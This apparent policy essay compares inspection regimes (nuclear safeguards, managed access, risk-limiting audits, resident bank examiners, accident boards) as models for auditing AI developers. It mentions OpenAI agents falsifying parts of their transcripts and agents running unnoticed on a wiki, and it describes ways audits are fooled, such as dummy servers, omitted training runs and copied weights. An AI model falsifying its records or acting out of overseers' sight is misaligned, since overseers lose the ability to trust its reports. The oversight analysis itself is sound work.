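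He also doubts that penalties would correct this. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report carries a 50% chance of losing that client for five years. The harsh report then costs the auditor $2.5 million on average. If a lenient report carries a 10% chance of a $745,000 fine, it costs $74,500 on average. The fine would have to be about $25 million for the two reports to cost the same. Some auditors may report honestly anyway, but a developer that is free to choose its auditor can avoid them.

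After 2008, regulators considered assigning rating agencies at random. Scholl objects that doing this with AI auditors would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. This seems too pessimistic, because auditors can compete for something other than the developer's approval. Auditors in Gujarat earned more for accurate readings. A public body could similarly give more assignments to AI auditors whose findings held up when another team repeated the work. That would reward better methods where the work can be repeated, but it would help less with forecasts of rare disasters, which may stay unresolved for years.

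### A common fund and an auditor of auditors

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund so that developers no longer pay their assessors directly. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report a company that interfered with their work.

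The fund would stop an assessor's next fee from depending on a particular finding. Neither METR's donors nor Anthropic's payments to Accenture can do this for the whole industry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money and bring the founding members together. The Forum's members are the developers, so they could shape the fund's rules unless outsiders controlled its board. Rotating assessors would also lose experience. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before its staff began working inside the company, and a replacement would need months to learn as much. The fund could not compel access, so a developer could still refuse the assessor the fund chose.

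Auditors also need oversight. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects samples of auditors' work and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. An equivalent for AI could reopen a random selection of finished audits, repeat some of the tests and read the evidence the developer redacted. For METR's November assessment, such a body could have told readers whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusion, so that they did not have to rely on METR alone.

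Such a body would need legal authority, because developers could otherwise refuse it access, as they can refuse auditors. It would also be another place secrets could leak from. Staffing may be the hardest problem, because few people outside the developers can judge this work, and many of them already work for the auditors that the new body would inspect.

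## Which inspection designs from other fields would work for AI?

Proposals for AI audits often cite nuclear inspectors, bank examiners or air crash investigators as proof that outsiders can check secretive organisations. Those inspectors depend on conditions that AI may not meet, and some of them failed badly when a condition was missing. Five conditions matter most:

- A countable item: the inspector can say what one unit is and notice when some are missing.
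- A complete list: the inspector knows of every place or object that needs checking.
- Records that show tampering: nobody can change them later without leaving a sign.
- A right of entry: the inspector can look even if the site would rather refuse.
- A second source of evidence: some of the information comes from outside the inspected party's control.

Few designs need all five conditions. An air crash investigator, for example, needs recordings and access to the wreckage, but not a list of every aircraft. A design can be borrowed for AI if AI meets the conditions that design depends on, or if somebody could build what is missing.

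### Counting nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors then check the declarations. For each plant, they calculate a balance over a fixed period:

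unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and has 517 kg at the end, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That could be theft, measurement error or residue in the pipes.

To judge whether 3 kg matters, inspectors use the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The glossary also lists estimates of how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts, from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 1–3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. Inspectors use these times to decide how often to visit. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a report.

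According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, advisers proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements. Baker cites critics who think half or even an eighth of a significant quantity could be enough for a weapon.

An agreed quantity still helps inspectors decide how much to check. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kg could empty four cans, and inspectors would have to check 87 cans at random for a 90% chance of finding an empty one. The thief could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 cans. A rough check would miss that, but precise measurements of only five cans would catch it more than 90% of the time. Inspectors therefore check many containers roughly and a few precisely.

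Accounting is weaker at large plants. If a plant handles 2,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, inspectors can't distinguish a loss of 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities, from measurement error. Compute accounting has the same weakness when the auditor is unsure how efficiently the chips worked.

Seals and cameras save nuclear inspectors from counting everything again. If the seal on a store is intact and the camera shows that nobody went in, the last count still holds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for AI, notes that nuclear facilities have more than 23,000 such seals. Inspectors also visit at random times with as little as 24 hours' notice. At some plants, the operator has to declare figures for certain deliveries before knowing whether anyone will check them, and then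 leave the deliveries untouched for a set time in case an inspector comes.

All this requires a permanent organisation. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared. Iraq accepted these inspections while it worked towards a bomb at secret sites, and the world learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that these inspections missed. Yet Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity from a declared site under these safeguards. The accounting may well have deterred cheating where it applied, but states could still cheat at undeclared sites.

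The negotiators had left this gap partly because they expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants. After Iraq, the IAEA set out to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to adopt. Those that do must report more of their activities, including uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can also ask to visit almost any location and wipe surfaces there for traces of nuclear material. They used these powers to find man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran.

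The Additional Protocol lets inspectors follow up a suspicion, but they still need a reason to suspect a particular place. According to Baker, they depend on tips from national intelligence agencies. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states under the protocol for undeclared material or activities.

A state can also shut inspectors out. Iran admitted them almost daily until the US and Israeli strikes of June 2025, and has since kept them from the bombed sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly ten significant quantities. Its director general wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude" that nobody had diverted declared material. AI auditors should copy this wording, because it lets the agency withhold a clean verdict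 when Iran refuses entry, without having to prove that Iran is cheating.

### Can chips or training runs play the part of uranium?

AI chips are the better candidate because they are physical objects, few companies can design them, and their serial numbers and secret keys are hard to copy. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, checking compliance with rules on large-scale training could become about as difficult as nuclear verification, which states have managed. That preparation includes finding ways to inspect chips without exposing what is running on them.

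Nobody yet has a complete list of AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* explains that US export records show companies' total shipments but not what a data centre holds today. US rules require inventory logs only from one approved class of foreign data centres. The paper proposes a central registry of the chips' serial numbers and owners.

Inspectors also have to check that the chips they count are real. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three men accused of diverting servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. The dummies allegedly fooled a government audit. Nuclear inspectors already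 know about this method, and the IAEA's glossary lists dummy fuel assemblies among the ways to hide a theft.

A few countermeasures would make such fakes much harder:

- The inspector switches on a random sample of chips and has each one sign a message with its secret key.
- The owner has to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24–48 hours. One study found that data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips a year because of faults, so a few more removals would add little work.
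- A trusted server measures how long a chip takes to answer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. This works only once the chip is running, and an attacker who controls the server can fake the result.

Inspectors can also look for undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. Baker and colleagues add satellite images, suppliers' records and checks for hidden rooms, but expect well-hidden sites, such as underwater data centres, to be hard to find with these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspection is already feasible, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

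The bigger difficulty is that a chip count doesn't show what the chips did. Nuclear inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring how enriched a uranium sample is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from forbidden computation. Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, since the same centrifuges can make material for a power station or a bomb.

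Training runs are closer to what an auditor cares about, but they are events, and a material balance doesn't work for the models they produce. The nuclear calculation works because plutonium that leaves the store is no longer in it, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A developer could have one copy in January and one in December, and the balance would be zero even if a thief had taken ten copies in between.

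Inspectors could account for chip-hours, because a chip can't spend the same hour on both a secret run and a declared one. That makes chip-hours AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. But 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, while better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of chip-hours. Regulators would have to keep lowering the amount of computing that counts as a "significant quantity", and that threshold would never cover fine-tuning an existing model.

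### Managed access

A chemical plant can be hard to inspect for almost the opposite reason, because a visitor may learn too much. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to carry out a surprise "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The site may belong to a drug company that has nothing to do with weapons but has valuable recipes to protect.

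The convention deals with this through managed access. The site can put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to checking for particular banned substances, so that the inspectors learn nothing about other products. It can also have the inspectors visit a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random, instead of all of them. But if the site withholds full access, the host state must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

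Arms control treaties use similar precautions. According to Baker, inspectors under US-Russian agreements have counted the warheads on missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' design.

This design would suit many questions in an AI audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether graders saw the model's chains of thought in any of 60 training runs. The developer doesn't want to reveal the architecture, which appears in the same files. Under managed access:

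1. The auditor draws ten runs at random.
2. The developer masks the parts of each file that describe the architecture.
3. Both sides read a short program that checks what the graders received, and then run it on the ten files.
4. The program prints only "yes" or "no" for each run.
5. If the developer considers one file too sensitive even for this, it has to offer other evidence about that run, such as the grader's own logs.

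The auditor learns ten answers and nothing about the architecture. If the graders saw the chains of thought in five of the 60 runs, the auditor has a 61% chance of finding at least one of those runs. Drawing more runs would raise that chance without exposing more secrets.

AI companies already have many of the protective tools, such as the time-limited access that Hurel and colleagues recommend, but these tools do not oblige a developer to answer an auditor's questions. If a developer refuses to answer, the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sometimes allow the auditor to tell readers about the refusal. Managed access would require the developer to find another way to answer.

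Managed access works best when the auditor can say exactly what to look for. It is much less useful for finding a risk that nobody has thought of, because the evidence might be in something hidden from the auditor. The files also have to be genuine. The chemical version has never had its hardest test, a challenge inspection, because no state had requested one by 2025, although inspectors regularly practise them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes challenge inspections for data centres suspected of exceeding a limit on computing. These would work only if states or regulators were willing to request them.

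### An election audit with numbers

A risk-limiting audit checks an election result by examining a random sample of paper ballots. If the reported winner lost, the audit has at most a small, known chance of confirming the result. Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

Suppose machines counted 100,000 ballots and reported 55,000 votes for Garcia and 45,000 for Smith. Officials set the risk limit at 5%. They draw paper ballots at random, return each one after reading it, and keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply the score by 1.1 for every Garcia ballot, which is her reported share divided by a half, and by 0.9 for every Smith ballot. They accept the result if the score reaches 20.

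If the race was really a tie, the two kinds of ballot are equally likely, and the average multiplier is (1.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 1. The score then doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If Smith really won, the chance is even smaller. If the first 600 ballots include 330 for Garcia and 270 for Smith, the score is 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, and the audit can stop. If only 320 of the 600 were for Garcia, the score would be about 2.7 and the officials would keep drawing. If the score never reaches 20, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machines' result.

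An audit needs far fewer ballots if officials can match each one to the machine's record of it. Garcia leads by 10,000 votes, and each Smith ballot misread as a Garcia ballot adds two votes to that lead. So the result can be wrong only if the machines misread at least 5,000 ballots, or 5%. If they misread that many, a random sample of 59 ballots would have less than a 5% chance of all matching their records.

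An AI auditor could use the same method to check a test score. Suppose a developer's limit is 25%, and it reports that its model succeeded in 2,000 of 10,000 attempts at hacking tasks, or 20%. If the true rate had reached the limit, the grading software must have marked at least 500 successes as failures, which is 5% of all attempts. The auditor draws 59 attempts at random, reads the transcripts and grades them again. If the true rate were 25% or higher, there would be less than a 5% chance that all 59 grades matched.

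That guarantee covers only the grading, and it depends on the transcripts being reliable. Paper ballots are good evidence because voters marked them, or could check them, before anyone knew the result, and the counting machine can't alter them afterwards. Election officials also record how many ballots each box holds, seal the boxes and compare the total with the number of people who voted. If someone replaced the ballots before the audit, the audit would confirm a false result with high confidence.

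AI evaluations usually have no such record. The developer's software writes the transcripts, the developer can choose which to hand over, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts last summer. A closer equivalent to paper would be a separate computer that neither the model nor the testing staff can access. It would record every attempt as it happens and send hashes of the records to an outsider before anyone knows the scores.

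Even with a perfect record, a risk-limiting audit could guarantee that the developer reported its test score correctly, but not that the model is safe. Unlike ballots, which are themselves the election result, test transcripts are only evidence of what the model might do elsewhere, and no full hand count could settle that question.

### Examiners who live at the bank

American regulators keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks all year. The law lets these examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose them or send them away. The national nuclear regulator similarly keeps two resident inspectors at each plant. An evaluator embedded at an AI company also works on site, but only at the company's invitation.

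Close supervision seems to do some good. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared banks of similar size that received different amounts of attention from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed watches the largest banks in each of its districts more closely, and a bank of a given size may rank among the largest in one district but not in another. The more closely watched banks held safer loans, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

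But supervisors who apply the same rules can reach different verdicts. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tested this by comparing federal and state supervisors' ratings of the same banks. The two take turns examining many American banks with state charters, on a schedule that the bank doesn't control, and both use the same scale from 1 to 5. Differences between their ratings therefore can't be explained by one supervisor having worse banks.

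Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital when the federal supervisor was in charge. More banks failed where state supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. It linked the leniency to greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to fewer resources.

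The study covered mostly smaller banks that examiners visit from time to time, so it doesn't show that stationing examiners at a bank makes them lenient. The evidence for that is weaker. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and reported that its examiners deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up.

Resident examiners can also miss activity that a company leaves out of its reports. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by one of its London offices, although its regulator had dozens of examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the portfolio containing these trades out of its routine reports to the examiners. They had the legal right to ask about the trades, but they first had to know that the portfolio existed. An embedded evaluator who relies on a developer's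 list of training runs could similarly miss a run that the list omits.

AI developers could copy the rotation of inspectors that made the study by Agarwal and colleagues possible. METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic, so nobody can tell whether its judgements are lenient or harsh. If METR and another organisation took turns on a fixed schedule and used the same scale, readers could compare their judgements. OpenAI has four assessors, but each examines something different, so readers can't compare their judgements.

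AI audits should probably not copy the confidentiality of bank examiners' reports and ratings. The public relies on the bank regulator to act on them. No regulator with similar powers backs METR, so publication is the main way its findings can have consequences.

### Investigating after an accident

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. It is independent of the agency that regulates aviation. Several of its legal powers bear directly on what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026:

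| NTSB power or rule | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Investigators decide which questions to pursue | OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, none about the company's safeguards |
| They can enter the site, copy records and subpoena documents and witnesses | The team had to ask for each dataset, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered |
| They can test aircraft and parts | The team could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents |
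| Operators must report accidents at once and preserve wreckage and recordings | OpenAI said that a rebuild erased an earlier message board, though it had kept the old system's storage |
| The board publishes its findings without the company's approval | OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information |

The board relies on engineers from manufacturers and airlines, who know the aircraft best. The companies can't send lawyers or insurers, and the board writes the conclusions itself. Courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though the facts that investigators collect can still reach a court. This rule gives companies and witnesses less reason to withhold information.

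The NTSB makes recommendations, which the regulator can reject. It can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft, so its influence comes largely from its reputation for identifying the causes of accidents correctly.

Of these designs, accident investigation needs the fewest changes to work for AI. It starts from an event that has already happened, so investigators don't need an agreed unit of danger or a complete list of models. They do need a right of entry, which a law could provide, and good recordings. Regulators require airliners to carry protected flight recorders so that recordings exist if there is an accident. AI agents would need equivalent logs, stored where the agents can't access them.

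The weak point in applying accident investigation to AI is detecting accidents. People notice when an airliner crashes, but AI agents used a German wiki for about two months before outsiders made it public. Laws that require developers to report incidents help only when the developer has noticed an incident and accepts that it counts as one.

Aviation also has a way to learn about near-misses. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional. Brundage and colleagues stress that near-misses are often early warnings of serious harm. A similar channel for AI engineers would also help those who are afraid to speak to an auditor.

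### Does software change too fast and copy too easily?

Some people doubt that inspection designs from any of these fields would work for AI. Nuclear inspectors can visit once a month because it takes weeks to turn material into a bomb. A developer can fine-tune a model in an afternoon and switch off a filter in seconds, so no schedule of visits is frequent enough. Checking inventory can reveal stolen plutonium but not a stolen model, because the thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* adds that AI abilities can jump unexpectedly. It concludes that inspectors have to monitor computations in real time, and ideally prevent violations instead of detecting them later. The hardware to do this could take several years to develop.

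This objection rules out any plan that treats a model the way nuclear inspectors treat nuclear material. Once the weights have leaked, no inspection can count the copies, so the useful inspection is one that checks the company's security before a leak.

This objection is less convincing against plans that inspect what surrounds the model. Data centres take months or years to build, and chips, power lines and the people who approve releases also change slowly. Bank traders change their positions within seconds too, so examiners check limits, records and controls instead of every trade. Software is easier to check than uranium in one respect, because comparing hashes takes little computation and reveals a change to even a single character, while inspectors have to check many nuclear seals in person. If every change to a model goes into a log that the developer can't rewrite, an auditor who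 visits once a month can review the whole month.

But auditors can't use a log to find a model that nobody entered in it. Inspectors in Iraq had the same problem with undeclared buildings, and software is easier to hide. There may be no technical way to find small training runs and copied weights, in which case auditors will have to depend on employees who are willing to talk.

The designs therefore differ greatly in how soon they could work for AI. Resident examiners and accident investigators mainly need new laws. Managed access and election-style audits need better records, which developers could start keeping now. Nuclear-style accounting needs a registry and new technology, and would still detect only large-scale computing.

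| Design | What it needs | Does AI have it now? | What somebody would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material accounting | A countable item, an agreed significant quantity, seals and regular inspections | Partly: chips are countable, but no complete list exists and a chip count doesn't show use | A chip registry, signed records of what chips did, and a computing threshold that regulators keep updating |
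| Additional Protocol | A right to visit undeclared sites, and tips about where to look | No general right of entry; satellite images and power data could provide some leads | A law or treaty that grants access, and a protected channel for tips |
| Managed access | A specific question, genuine records, and a duty to answer in another way if the site withholds something | Partly: companies can mask secrets but rarely have to offer an alternative | Standard terms that include this duty, and programs that return only the answer |
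| Risk-limiting audit | A complete set of trustworthy records, a random draw and a full count as a fallback | Rarely: developers' own systems write and store the transcripts | Separate recorders, with hashes lodged outside the company before scoring |
| Resident examiners | Permanent access by law, examiners the company can't choose, and a regulator that acts | Only by invitation, at a few companies | A legal right of access, rotation between organisations, and a common rating scale |
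| Accident investigation board | Prompt reports, preserved recordings, and power to enter, test and subpoena | Some states require or will soon require incident reports, but no AI board has these powers | An independent board, protected agent logs, and a confidential channel for near-misses |
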